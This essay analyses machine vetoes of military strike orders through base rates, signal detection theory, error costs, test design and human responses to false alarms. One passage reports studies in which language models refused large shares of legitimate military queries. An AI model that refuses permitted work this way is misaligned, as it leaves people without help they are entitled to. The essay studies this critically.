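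Axelsson then compared this requirement with published tests of real detectors. Several had false-alarm rates between ten and a thousand times too high. A few came close to the target, though it was unclear whether they would do as well outside the tests. Axelsson acknowledged that the figures for the imaginary site are guesses, but the resulting advice doesn't depend on the exact numbers. A false-alarm rate should be judged against the number of intrusions one expects, not the number of harmless events. For the veto in the first example, "five false alarms for every bad order" is therefore much more informative than "wrong about 5 percent of sound orders", though both are true.

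Swets, Dawes and Monahan (2000) noted in *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* that buyers of cockpit warning systems commonly demanded a high detection rate and did not mention false alarms. They also cited an extreme case from airport security, a detector for plastic explosives that was expected to catch 95 percent of bombs and flag 5 percent of harmless luggage. Its detection rate was slightly higher than that of the veto imagined here. It was estimated to raise 5 million false alarms for every bomb it found, which implies roughly one bomb in 95 million bags. Bad strike orders are far more common than that, even by the official casualty figures.

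Each rule that lawyers add to a veto to catch another kind of bad order also tends to produce more false alarms. In Arkin and colleagues' ethical governor, for instance, one violated prohibition is enough to block an attack. Suppose a veto has 20 rules, and each wrongly blocks 0.25 percent of sound orders, independently of the others. Together, the rules would block almost 5 percent of sound orders. For the total to fall to 0.09 percent, each rule could wrongly block only about one sound order in 22,000. Real rules would overlap, so the total would grow more slowly than in this example.

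### Evidence that overlaps

Signal detection theory describes what a veto's designers can gain by moving its threshold. Engineers developed the theory in the 1950s for electronic signals, and psychologists then adopted it.

The theory assumes that a detector reduces the evidence about each case to a single number. Swets and colleagues illustrate this with glaucoma. High pressure in the eye suggests the disease, but the pressures found in healthy and diseased eyes overlap. In their example, pressures range from 0 to 40 in healthy eyes and from 10 to 50 in diseased ones. A reading between 10 and 40 could come from either kind, so any cutoff in that range will misclassify some eyes.

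A machine that can veto strikes gives each order a suspicion score. Bad orders tend to score higher than sound ones, but the distributions overlap. An order to strike a military headquarters in a former school might score high because children's murals are still on the walls, while an order to strike a real school might score low because every database lists it as a barracks.

If both distributions are bell curves of the same width, a single number, *d*′ ("d-prime"), describes how well the veto separates them. It is the distance between their averages in standard deviations, the usual unit of a bell curve's width. In the first example, 5 percent of sound orders score above the threshold, so the threshold is 1.64 standard deviations above their average. Ninety percent of bad orders score above it, so it is 1.28 standard deviations below their average. The two averages are therefore about 2.93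 standard deviations apart.

Each threshold gives one sensitivity and one false-alarm rate. Plotting these pairs, with sensitivity on the vertical axis and false-alarm rate on the horizontal, gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. It runs from the bottom left corner, where the machine vetoes no strikes, to the top right, where it vetoes every strike. Changing the threshold moves the machine to a different point on the curve, but raising the curve requires better evidence or better use of it.

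The area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy, is the probability that a randomly chosen bad order receives a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one. Random guessing would give an area of 0.5, and a perfect veto would give 1. The invented veto's *d*′ of 2.93 corresponds to an area of about 0.98. Swets and colleagues report 0.97 for the better HIV screening tests they examined, and 0.81 for general radiologists who judged whether abnormalities on mammograms were malignant. The invented veto is thus very accurate, and building one like it for a battlefield would be a considerable achievement.

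Raising the threshold is enough to make half of this veto's alarms correct, but the veto then catches fewer bad orders. It would catch about 68 percent of them at a base rate of 1 percent and about 31 percent at a base rate of 0.1 percent, down from 90 percent. To keep catching 90 percent, the designers would need much better evidence, with a *d*′ of about 3.6 at the higher base rate and 4.4 at the lower one.

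These calculations depend on the tails of the bell curves, where nobody has data. The real distribution of bad orders could have a different shape, with a cluster of orders that the veto rates as sound because it uses the same faulty intelligence that produced them. The veto would miss those orders at any reasonable threshold.

### What the two errors cost

No armed force appears to have published an estimate of how much harm a false veto does. The harm is mildest when the target is a bunker that will still be there tomorrow, and staff spend an hour confirming that it is what they thought. A mobile target may escape in that hour, and a missile launcher that escapes may fire on a city that night.

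A false alarm can do more harm when soldiers on the ground have called for air support. If the veto blocks a sound strike on the people shooting at them, they stay under fire until someone overrides the veto or they find another way out. They may be killed, and they may also fall back on artillery that is less precise than the blocked strike, putting more civilians at risk.

Delay may even turn a sound order into a bad one, as when ISIS moved a mortar before the coalition's bomb fell near the Qaiyara rail yard. A false objection to a strike on a mobile target gives the target time to leave and civilians time to arrive, which can make the order a bad one if the staff don't look again before they fire.

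The harm from a miss also varies. A strike on the wrong target may destroy an empty building or, as in Minab, hit a school with children inside. The strike wastes the weapon, the intended target usually survives, and the force may lose the cooperation of local people and allies. If the order was criminal, those who carried it out may have committed a war crime.

A soldier must refuse an order known to be criminal, however useful the strike would be. But a machine with a veto acts on suspicion, and hardly any strike is completely free of suspicion. Even someone who believes the prohibition on unlawful killing is absolute has to decide how much suspicion is enough to stop a strike. Lowering that threshold stops more unlawful strikes but also blocks more lawful ones.

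### The best threshold

Let *M* be how much worse a miss is than a correct veto, and *F* how much worse a false veto is than letting a sound order proceed. Vetoing a strike is better when the probability that the order is bad, times *M*, exceeds the probability that it is sound, times *F*. The odds that the order is bad must therefore be greater than *F*/*M*.

Those odds depend on the base rate and on the evidence. The strength of the evidence is the likelihood ratio: how much more often bad orders produce a given suspicion score than sound orders do. Multiplying the likelihood ratio by the starting odds, *b*/(1 − *b*), gives the odds after the veto has seen the evidence. The veto should therefore object whenever the likelihood ratio is greater than

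((1 − *b*) / *b*) × (*F* / *M*).

Swets and colleagues give a slightly longer version, which lists the benefits of correct decisions separately, and credit it to Peterson, Birdsall and Fox (1954). The first factor makes the veto require stronger evidence when bad orders are rare, and the second lets it object on weaker evidence when misses do more harm.

If 1 percent of orders are bad and a miss is as harmful as a false veto, the machine should veto an order only when the evidence is at least 99 times as likely to appear with a bad order as with a sound one. If a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false veto, the required ratio falls to 0.99. The next table shows the results for the same detector, with a *d*′ of 2.93, again for 10,000 strikes of which 100 are bad.

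| Cost of a miss, relative to a false veto | Bad orders caught | Sound orders blocked | Share of objections that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 46 | 12 | 79% |
| 10 times | 75 | about 120 | 38% |
| 100 times | 93 | about 715 | 12% |
| 1,000 times | 99 | about 2,480 | 4% |

If missing a bad order is considered as bad as a false veto, four in five objections are right, but more than half of the bad orders get through. If a miss is considered 100 times as bad, the veto catches 93 percent of bad orders, and about one objection in nine is right. Every row uses the same detector, with the best threshold for that row's weighting. For this detector and base rate, the best threshold produces mostly false alarms once a miss is considered more than about five times as bad as a false veto.

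Suppose that commanders who consider a miss 100 times as bad as a false veto get tired of false alarms and ask for the stricter threshold, at which four vetoes in five are correct. If each false veto counts as one unit of harm, the 7 misses and 715 false vetoes at the lower threshold add up to about 1,430 units. The stricter threshold produces only 12 false vetoes but 54 misses, for a total of about 5,440. A larger share of its vetoes are correct, but by the commanders' own values its errors do almost four times as much harm.

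With a hard stop, which cancels a strike outright, however, a ratio of 100 to 1 implies that a force should stop bombing if it believes 1 percent of its orders are bad. A false veto then loses the entire value of a sound strike, or 1 unit. Without any veto, carrying out all 10,000 strikes would include 100 bad ones at 100 units each, a loss of 10,000 units. Cancelling them all would lose 9,900 units, 1 for each sound strike. Commanders who carry on must think that the ratio is lower or that bad orders are rarer, unless they have not considered the question.

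A lower ratio of 10 to 1 avoids this problem, but the best veto is still wrong in about six objections out of ten. High ratios make more sense for a soft stop, where a false alarm may take only ten minutes of a lawyer's time. But at a ratio of 1,000 to 1 and 1,000 strikes a day, the veto would raise about 258 objections daily, which would take 43 hours to review at ten minutes each. The formula treats every false alarm as equally harmful, which stops being true once the lawyers run out of time and strikes start to queue.

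### Who sets the ratio

The best threshold changes with the situation, but designers often don't adjust it. Swets and colleagues give the example of HIV tests. Manufacturers had chosen the thresholds for screening donated blood, where a false alarm wastes a pint of blood. The thresholds stayed the same when doctors began using the tests to diagnose people, and across groups in which estimated infections ranged from 30 to 45,000 per 100,000 people. If the consequences of errors were the same in every group, the best threshold, expressed as a likelihood ratio, would have ranged from about 3,000 down to nearly 1.

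A veto tuned on one campaign could go wrong in the same way if used in another. A single threshold also fits poorly within one campaign, since a false veto does much more harm when troops are under fire than when the target is a bunker. And if a command adopts an unlawful aim and the base rate jumps to 20 percent, the threshold should drop sharply, but the people with authority to lower it may be the ones who gave the orders.

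Officials rarely say how serious they consider each of the two errors. Swets and colleagues ask how many safe people a hospital should detain as dangerous to avoid releasing one who turns out to be violent, and observe that no court has ever answered with a number. A defense ministry would probably be just as reluctant to say how many sound strikes it would give up to prevent one attack on a school, because any number would offend somebody.

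A veto's threshold implies a ratio between the harm of missing a bad order and the harm of blocking a sound one, even if nobody chose that ratio. The veto in the first example, which catches 90 percent of bad orders and blocks 5 percent of sound ones, has the best threshold for someone who considers a miss about 58 times as bad as a false veto. An engineer who picked those round figures because they looked good would have set that ratio for the whole force.

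Letting individuals set their own alarm thresholds can be worse. In the 1970s the US Air Force took 149 metal specimens to 17 bases, where more than 250 technicians examined them for cracks with ultrasound or electrical currents. Some technicians almost never raised a false alarm, while others raised one for nearly every uncracked specimen. The technicians also differed in skill, but Swets and colleagues concluded that nobody was controlling their thresholds.

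Commanders cannot tell from the share of wrong objections whether a veto is well designed. If a miss is counted as 100 times as bad as a false veto, then at the best threshold for the detector described here, one in nine objections is right. The same is true of a much poorer veto that catches only half of the bad orders and blocks 3.9 percent of the sound ones. The poorer veto would also be less of a nuisance, objecting about 440 times per 10,000 strikes instead of 810. Telling the two apart requires knowing how many bad orders each one missed.

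## How well a veto's error rates can be measured

An armed force can test a veto on past orders that experts have sorted into sound and bad, or put the veto into service and investigate what follows. Either way, bad orders are scarce, and people often can't determine or agree on which orders were bad.

### What a perfect score proves

A veto that raises no false alarms on a batch of sound orders could still have a false-alarm rate above zero, because a small batch may not contain an order that would trigger one. If the true rate is *f*, the chance that *n* independent sound orders produce no false alarm is (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

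Testers usually work at 95 percent confidence, which means they rule out a false alarm rate if a veto with that rate would have less than a 5 percent chance of producing so few false alarms in the test. To show that the rate is below 0.1 percent, they need about 3,000 sound orders without a single false alarm. If one false alarm occurs, they need about 4,700 sound orders in total.

When 0.1 percent of orders are bad, a veto that catches 90 percent of them needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.09 percent for half of its objections to be right. A vendor's test of 300 sound orders is too small to establish a rate that low, because even a perfect score shows only that the rate is below 1 percent. If the true rate were just under 1 percent, about 11 objections in 12 would be wrong.

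The same reasoning applies to sensitivity. If a veto catches 20 bad orders out of 20, we can conclude only that its sensitivity exceeds about 86 percent. If it misses one of the 20, that lower limit drops to 78 percent. To show a sensitivity above 95 percent, it would have to catch 59 bad orders without a miss.

Sound orders are plentiful, though someone has to confirm that each one was sound. Bad orders are much harder to collect. If 0.1 percent of orders are bad, the 26,026 strikes of the anti-ISIS coalition's first three years included about 26 bad ones, and the coalition would have had to identify them all. Developers would also want to use those cases to build the veto, and a case they have used that way is no longer a fair test of it.

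These limits assume that the test orders are independent and resemble the ones the veto will face. A tester learns less from 3,000 orders in one campaign, many of them against similar compounds and drawn from the same database, than from 3,000 unrelated orders.

### Easy cases and hard ones

Testers who lack real bad orders can write artificial ones or plant them among real orders, but the measured error rates then depend on what they write. The easiest bad orders to invent are obviously unlawful, such as an order to shoot prisoners.

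Suppose, with invented numbers, that a veto catches 99 percent of obviously bad orders but only 40 percent of those that rest on outdated intelligence. If four fifths of the bad orders in a test are obvious, the veto catches 87 percent of the bad orders in the test. If human reviewers have already removed most of the obvious ones in the field, leaving them as a tenth of the bad orders there, the same veto catches 46 percent. The false-alarm rate can mislead in the same way if the sound orders in the test are mostly easy cases, such as strikes on isolated bunkers.

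Two tests of language models, the software behind chatbots, show how much the choice of cases can affect the results. In *ARMOR 2025*, Johns, Jin and colleagues (2026) gave 21 models 519 multiple-choice questions about the law of war, the rules of engagement and American military ethics regulations. Average accuracy ranged from 81 to 95 percent, and no model refused more than 1.7 percent of the questions. In *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models*, FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues (2026) tested 31 public models on 221 legitimate queries written by US Army veterans. Refusal rates ranged from 25.8 to 98.2 percent.

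GPT-5 Mini took both tests, answering 94.3 percent of the first set correctly and refusing 94.7 percent of the second. Johns and colleagues had screened out violent content to avoid setting off the models' safety filters, while the veterans had chosen queries because models were likely to refuse them, so neither figure is an estimate of how often the model would refuse in ordinary military work. FitzGerald and colleagues also had other language models write variations on the veterans' queries, and all 31 tested models refused fewer of those. GPT-4.1's refusal rate fell from 87 to 52 percent.

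Refusing a question is also different from objecting to a strike. None of these models was screening orders, and the tests contained only legitimate requests, so a model that answered everything would have had a perfect refusal rate of zero. The results do suggest that a veto built on a general-purpose model could object to lawful strikes because of their wording. Johns and colleagues found that terms like "engage" and "hostile intent" seemed to trigger refusals even when the question was about lawful conduct, and nearly every strike order contains such language. The makers of the models in both tests have since released newer ones, so current rates may be quite different.

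### Maven away from the desert

A veto that checks images of a target would depend on object recognition, and public reports on Maven show how much its accuracy can vary. Maven sent its first algorithm to the Middle East in December 2017. Trajectory Magazine's *Operationalizing Project Maven* reports that a week into combat trials, the algorithm could identify people, vehicles and types of buildings with about 80 percent accuracy. But *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Katrina Manson's book on the program, reports that more than half of Maven's detections in its early use in Somalia were wrong.

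These two figures may not conflict. A system can find 80 percent of the vehicles in a video while most of what it labels as vehicles is something else. A single "accuracy" figure does not separate sensitivity from false alarms, and published figures for Maven are rarely labeled as one or the other.

In tests with the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps that became public in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts. Performance was much worse in unfamiliar places. *Point, click, destroy*, another review of the book, reports that models with a 70 percent success rate in Afghanistan dropped to 30 percent in the Philippines, where the background was green jungle. Manson told The Wire China that detection scores in Ukraine fell to between 10 and 30 percent. The algorithms failed in snow and could not tell an intact tank from one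 with its turret blown off. The scores began to recover after the Americans collected new images and the vendors retrained the algorithms, but this took time, and a force may strike most in a war's opening days.

No newer overall figure appears to be public. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency runs Maven's computer vision. When The Cipher Brief asked the agency's then director, Vice Admiral Whitworth, about progress with AI in 2025, he said that latency, the delay in getting results, had improved by 80 percent, but he gave no figure for accuracy. In 2026 Manson said that recognition of Chinese vessels was still short of what anyone would want, despite an enormous collection of images. Arkin and colleagues' governor would run aboard drones, and Manson said in Bateman and Manson (2026), *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine*, that recognition there had not succeeded either.

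An enemy can also deliberately lower the accuracy. Airwars lists decoys, along with snow and dense foliage, among the things that hinder Maven. In *Sensing the Threat*, Pierson (2026), who formerly directed analysis at the same agency, warns that models trained on a fixed set of images can quickly become obsolete as adversaries modify their equipment and use deception. Pierson sensibly recommends continuous retraining, but retraining changes the veto, so 3,000 clean results for the old version do not establish the new one's false-alarm rate.

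The Pentagon's current schedule leaves little time to repeat the tests. Its January 2026 strategy requires it to adopt leading AI models within 30 days of their release. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that the Pentagon's capacity to evaluate these models has not kept up.

A model's confidence ratings cannot replace testing. In 2021 an experimental US Air Force targeting system was right about 25 percent of the time in real conditions, although its confidence rating was 90 percent, as Livingstone (2026) recounts in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*. The general who disclosed this attributed the errors to training on the wrong data. A governor that allowed attacks above 85 percent certainty would have let those errors through.

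### Orders that nobody can classify

Even with perfect object recognition, it may be unclear whether an order was bad. During the 2019 raid on the ISIS leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi in Barisha, Syria, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) reports that two men died and a third, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat said they were farm laborers on their way home. The US military rejected the claim and never released the results of a second review. Someone assembling a test set today would not know whether to label that order sound or bad.

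More evidence would probably settle the Barisha case, but it would not settle every dispute about proportionality. In *Unreliable Protection* (2020), Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues tested how reliably people judge proportionality by surveying 289 academic experts in law and ethics from 11 countries, 234 military officers from two countries, and laypeople. The experts and officers, unlike the laypeople, responded well to the factors that ought to matter. But neither the experts nor the officers came reasonably close to agreeing among themselves on how many civilian deaths a given military gain could justify. In a later paper, *In Bello Proportionality*, the researchers argued that such wide disagreement casts serious doubt on whether experts can offer any practical guidance.

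The survey asked about hypothetical dilemmas, and lawyers on one staff, who share training and a commander's guidance, may agree more often. Their agreement would make the veto easier to test, but lawyers elsewhere might still classify the orders differently.

Test designers can avoid the problem by leaving out disputed cases. Johns and colleagues had several annotators review some of their questions and dropped those on which the annotators disagreed. One remaining question describes an attack that will probably kill 15 civilians for a significant military advantage. The correct answer is that the attack may proceed only if the harm is not excessive and the force takes feasible precautions. That answer leaves open whether 15 deaths would be excessive, a judgment that a veto would require.

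Mistakes in classifying the orders can also ruin a measurement when bad orders are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 orders are bad, and a veto objects to exactly those 100. The lawyers who grade it recognize 90 of the bad orders and wrongly classify 1 percent of the sound ones, or 99, as bad. The veto objected to only 90 of the 189 orders they classified as bad, so they would measure its sensitivity as 48 percent when it is actually 100 percent.

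### Once the veto is in use

Real use would supply far more orders than any test, but it would not show which of them were bad. If the veto stops a strike, there are no results to investigate. Staff can re-examine the target and may discover that it is a school, but if they find nothing wrong, they may have missed the same thing they missed when the strike was ordered. To judge whether the strike would have been disproportionate, they would need to know how many people it would have killed, which they can never observe.

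After a veto is overridden, the strike goes ahead, so in principle someone can examine the result. Medical researchers can often judge an overridden alert from the patient's chart, but the evidence about a strike may lie under rubble in enemy territory. Armed forces also tend to investigate only when someone complains, and The New York Times found that even then the Pentagon dismissed many allegations with little evaluation.

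Closer review can change the assessment of a strike. In November 2015 the anti-ISIS coalition killed a child in Ramadi, Iraq, whom the people watching the video had mistaken for "an unknown heavy object". According to Airwars, the error was clear when reviewers replayed the footage on a 62-inch high-definition television. Airwars cites the case among reviews that happened only because someone had alleged civilian harm. Without the allegation, the strike would presumably have stayed on record as sound.

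Counting every override as a false alarm, because a commander reviewed the objection and judged it mistaken, would measure only what commanders think of the veto. If they overrode every objection, all of them would be recorded as false alarms, including any that were correct.

In medicine, the distortion that arises when a test's result affects who gets checked is called verification bias. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* illustrates it with the PSA blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors recommend a biopsy, which shows whether a man has cancer, only if his PSA is above a threshold such as 4 nanograms per milliliter. Few men below the threshold have a biopsy, so nobody knows how many cancers the test missed.

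The effect on a veto's measured error rates could be large. In the earlier example of 10,000 strikes, the veto caught 90 of 100 bad orders and wrongly objected to 495 sound ones. Suppose investigators review every order that drew an objection but only a random tenth of the 9,415 that passed, and correctly classify every order they review. Among the passed orders, they would find on average one of the ten bad ones and about 940 sound ones. If they calculate from the reviewed orders alone, the veto's sensitivity appears to be 99 percent instead of 90, and its false-alarm rate appears to be about 34 percent instead of 5.

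Investigators who know that they sampled a tenth of the passed orders can correct for this by counting each sampled order ten times. That gives the right answer on average, but a single investigation could be far off. About a third of the time, the sample would contain none of the ten misses, and the corrected sensitivity would be 100 percent. If it contained two, the corrected sensitivity would be 82 percent. The PSA paper also found the standard corrections inadequate when a test misses few cases.

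The correction also requires a random sample, which investigations that begin with complaints do not provide. They overrepresent strikes near towns, with surviving witnesses and a working telephone network. The standard of proof may also differ between vetoed and passed strikes. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans in which only 57 of 131 patients with normal or nearly normal results received the definitive X-ray test, and the researchers used a different standard for the other 74. A force does something similar if its lawyers study each objection but it treats a passed strike as sound when nobody complains.

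Random audits of passed strikes would avoid most of these biases, but they would be expensive. In the same example, auditors would have to investigate about 940 passed strikes, on average, to find one bad one. Khan and Gopal's ground survey, the most thorough of its kind, covered 103 sites.

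## How people respond to alarms that are usually false

The cry-wolf effect is the tendency to respond more slowly to an alarm, or not at all, because earlier alarms were false. In an early book on the effect, published in 1984, the psychologist Shlomo Breznitz argued that a warning loses credibility each time the danger fails to appear. Many later experiments found the effect, but its size depends heavily on whether people can check an alarm before acting on it.

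### Responding in proportion

In *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon and its Effect on Alarm Responses*, Bliss (1993) tested 138 university students who worked on other tasks while alarms interrupted them. A quarter, half or three quarters of the alarms were true, depending on the test condition. About 90 percent of the students responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true, a habit psychologists call probability matching. The other 10 percent responded to all the alarms or none. More urgent alarms and a harder main task changed response rates only modestly.

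Matching, or responding to alarms at the rate they are true, is a poor strategy for someone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 30 percent of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad. Someone who ignores every alarm is right 70 percent of the time, while someone who responds to a random 30 percent of them is right only 58 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7).

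Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarms and found more people at the extremes. In a simulated chemical plant control room, 56 students did arithmetic to order chemicals and decided whether to send each container of finished product back for rework. Meanwhile, an alarm system inspected the containers. In every group, it caught 80 percent of the faulty containers and flagged 40 percent of the good ones. The researchers varied only the base rate of faults, so that 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were true. They let the students practice with feedback, then told them the real figures.

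When 70 or 90 percent of the alarms were true, the students responded to almost all of them. When 10 percent were true, they responded to about 16 percent by the second half of the session. This average was close to the share of alarms that were true, but individual students behaved very differently. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them, 16 responded to some, and 3 responded to nearly all.

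Ignoring the alarms was reasonable in this experiment because the students had no way to check them, and the penalty for ignoring a true alarm was the same as for heeding a false one. Commanders who think bombing a school is far worse than delaying a strike would have less reason to ignore alarms.

Decision-makers may respond less to an algorithm as it flags more cases, or as they see it make more errors. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) formally models both possibilities. The two models would make opposite predictions about a command that adopts an unlawful aim. If the base rate of bad orders rises from 1 to 20 percent, the veto in the earlier example raises almost four times as many objections, and most of them are right. People who respond less as the number of objections grows would then pay less attention just as the objections became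 reliable.

The chemical plant experiment suggests that an alarm's errors matter more than how often it goes off. Based on the experiment's stated rates, the alarm went off for about 42 of every 100 containers in the group with the least reliable alarms and about 73 in the group with the most reliable. The students who heard more alarms responded to a larger share of them. But the researchers had told the students how reliable the alarms were, while a commander would have to notice an improvement in reliability without being told.

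### When people can check the alarm

A targeting staff can often consult other evidence before overriding an objection. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues gave 80 new students a similar option. Students could open a menu to inspect a heat image of the container, which always showed whether the alarm was true. Checking took about eight seconds, during which they could not work on the orders.

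The cry-wolf effect almost vanished. Even when nine alarms in ten were false, students checked most of them, and none ignored 90 percent or more. This group made the right decision on 98 percent of its alarms. Since about 10 percent of those alarms were true, the students must have acted on at least four fifths of the true ones, even if all their mistakes were ignoring true alarms. The groups whose alarms were 70 and 90 percent true made the right decision less often, 82 and 87 percent of the time, because they often acted without checking.

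The checking took time, and among students whose alarms were true half the time or less, the average number of chemical orders fell from about 75 in the first experiment to 61 in the second.

Manzey and colleagues then tried to discourage the checks. For 60 students, they added steps that lengthened each check to about 14 seconds. These students checked slightly less often, but only three ignored more than 80 percent of the alarms. Another 60 students kept the original eight-second check but had an extra task, opening and closing valves in a fixed sequence to replace coolant. This brought back some of the cry-wolf effect. When 10 percent of alarms were true, students now ignored most alarms, and 3 of the 12 in that group ignored more than 90 percent. When 30 percent were true, checking was still the most common response.

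A busy staff may therefore threaten a veto more than a slow check does. In the earlier example, 15 percent of the veto's objections were right, which puts it between those two groups.

The task in these experiments was also easier than it would be in a war, because the heat image was never wrong. A reviewer who checks an objection against the same outdated record that produced the bad order will find that the record supports the strike. More diligent checking could then make people more confident in overriding a correct objection.

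### Alarms and silence

An alarm also affects what people do when it is silent. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, distinguish compliance, the tendency to act when an alert calls for it, from reliance, the tendency not to act when there is no alert. A commander complies with the machine by stopping a strike it vetoes, and relies on it by letting other strikes go ahead without checking them further.

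Meyer proposed that compliance (acting on an alarm) and reliance (trusting the absence of one) are largely independent, with false alarms reducing compliance and misses reducing reliance. If so, people would be less likely to obey a veto system that raised many false alarms but missed little, but they would still trust it when it raised no objection.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley tested this in a study for the US Army, *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006). Thirty-two students used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while watching a deliberately hard-to-read gauge. They had to press a button when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that happened in half of the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also went off in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The last group's alarm never went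 off falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students in advance which kind of error to expect.

The false alarms did more harm. Students who got them took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true alarm, compared with 0.41 seconds for students with the perfect alarm. They were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no alarm (*d*′ of 2.04 versus 3.03).

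The students' joystick work also suffered, even before any alarm had sounded. This alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge while the alarm was quiet, but they seem to have kept watching the gauge. Dixon and colleagues suggest one explanation, which is that people notice a false alarm at once but may discover a miss late or never, so false alarms damage their general trust more. Misses by a strike veto could be even harder to notice.

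This experiment was small, with about eight students in each group. Manzey and colleagues found no clear sign in any of their own experiments that false alarms reduced reliance, though they acknowledge that other studies, including the one by Meyer and colleagues, found effects that crossed over. Some distrust of a veto system may even be useful when it raises no objection. In the earlier example, the system lets through 10 bad orders per 10,000 strikes, and people who keep checking have a chance of catching them.

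### The evidence from air traffic control

The best evidence against the cry-wolf effect comes from professionals at work. Air traffic control software raises a conflict alert when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close together. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined the radar tracks around 497 of these alerts at five facilities. They worked out whether each alert was true, whether an aircraft then changed its path, and how soon.

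Overall, 47 percent of the alerts were false. Wickens and colleagues found that controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not miss more of the true ones or respond to them later. Either result would have suggested that false alerts teach controllers to ignore alerts. Aircraft did not lose safe separation more often at those facilities either. The controllers had often dealt with the conflict before the alert appeared.

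This gives good reason to doubt that false alarms inevitably lead people to neglect true ones. But more than half of these alerts were right, compared with 15 percent for the example veto. The controllers were also watching the same aircraft on radar, so they resembled the students who could check the alarms. And a comparison of five facilities could easily miss a moderate effect.

Other studies found that controllers faced more false alerts than this. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62 percent of conflict alerts in en-route facilities were a nuisance, as were 91 percent of warnings that an aircraft was too low. However, they based these estimates partly on how often controllers responded, so a true alert that a controller wrongly ignored could have counted as a nuisance. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts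 in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers did not respond to most alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief, so a low response rate is weak evidence of alert fatigue.

The share of false alarms can be much higher still. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness* (2024) reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a system in West Africa's upper airspace and classified 313 as false. That share is closer to the 98 percent of a veto's objections that would be wrong at a base rate of 0.1 percent. With only two true alerts in 11 months, it would be hard to tell whether those controllers still responded to true alerts.

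Simulator studies give mixed results too. As more of the cockpit traffic alerts were false, student pilots in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* complied with them less and did better on a tracking task that stood in for flying. But participants in *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* ignored hazard warnings whether or not the warnings were fairly reliable. That paper also cites driving studies in which people complied about equally often at different false-alarm rates. The share of alarms that are true influences how people respond but doesn't fully determine it.

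### Deciding whether to shoot

Few experiments have tested anything like a veto with people who are deciding whether to fire. The closest involve identification aids for infantry, described in *Combat Identification (15au)* (Bryant, 2009), a summary of a Canadian defense research project. A device on the soldier's rifle sends a laser query, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet answers it, which amounts to an objection to shooting. If no answer comes, the target could be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend without a working transponder.

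The soldier's difficulty is therefore deciding how far to rely on silence. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands studied this with simulated aids, in work that Bryant summarizes. They recorded how often participants shot enemies and friends, and compared each person's readiness to shoot with the best level given the aid's reliability. Participants had trouble estimating that reliability themselves. They relied more on an aid when they trusted it, but their trust did not closely follow its accuracy. When the researchers told them how reliable the aid was, they trusted and used it appropriately.

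Information about false alarms may matter in a similar way. Knocton, Hunter and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias of an Automated Target Recognition System*, had people look for mines in sonar images with a detector set to a lower or a higher false-alarm rate. They told only half of the participants about the change. Among those who weren't told, the false-alarm rate had a significant effect. An armed force could tell its commanders what share of a veto system's objections are likely to be right, but it would have to measure that share first.

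Expectations about the enemy may matter as well. In another experiment in Bryant's summary, 28 Canadian reservists patrolled a simulated village and judged whether each person they met was a friend, a neutral or an enemy. Before some patrols, the researchers warned them of a general threat. The reservists then reported more enemies and mistook slightly more friends and neutrals for enemies, though this second effect was marginal. No machine contradicted them, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have responded to an objection. But a commander who has just read an alarming intelligence briefing may well need more persuading to accept one.

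### When a machine contradicts a decision

In most alarm experiments, the alarm sounds before people have made up their minds, whereas a veto comes after somebody has already decided. Recent studies of AI advice reproduce the veto situation by asking people for their own answer before showing them the machine's.

Participants in *What's the Difference?* (2026) chose a medical diagnosis, received an AI's opinion, and could then change their answer. They changed it in 45.7 percent of the trials where the AI disagreed and 1.2 percent of those where it agreed. Disagreement hardly lowered their average confidence, from 4.42 to 4.34 on a seven-point scale, but agreement raised it from 4.46 to 5.42. They took 2.7 seconds to decide when the AI agreed and 6.0 seconds when it disagreed.

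So people do listen to a machine that disagrees with them, at least at first. These participants had little experience with such systems and no long history of false alarms. Their response to agreement is more worrying for a veto system, because commanders who take its silence as approval may become more confident in the 10 bad orders it misses. Silence is probably less persuasive than open agreement, but no study here compares the two.

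People's willingness to change their minds when a machine disagrees is useful only if they do so more often when the machine is right. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) examined 3,544 cases in which an AI disagreed with a person's first choice. People switched to the AI's answer 48 percent of the time when it was right and 34 percent when it was wrong. The difference is statistically solid but quite small, given that people were choosing between a right answer and a wrong one.

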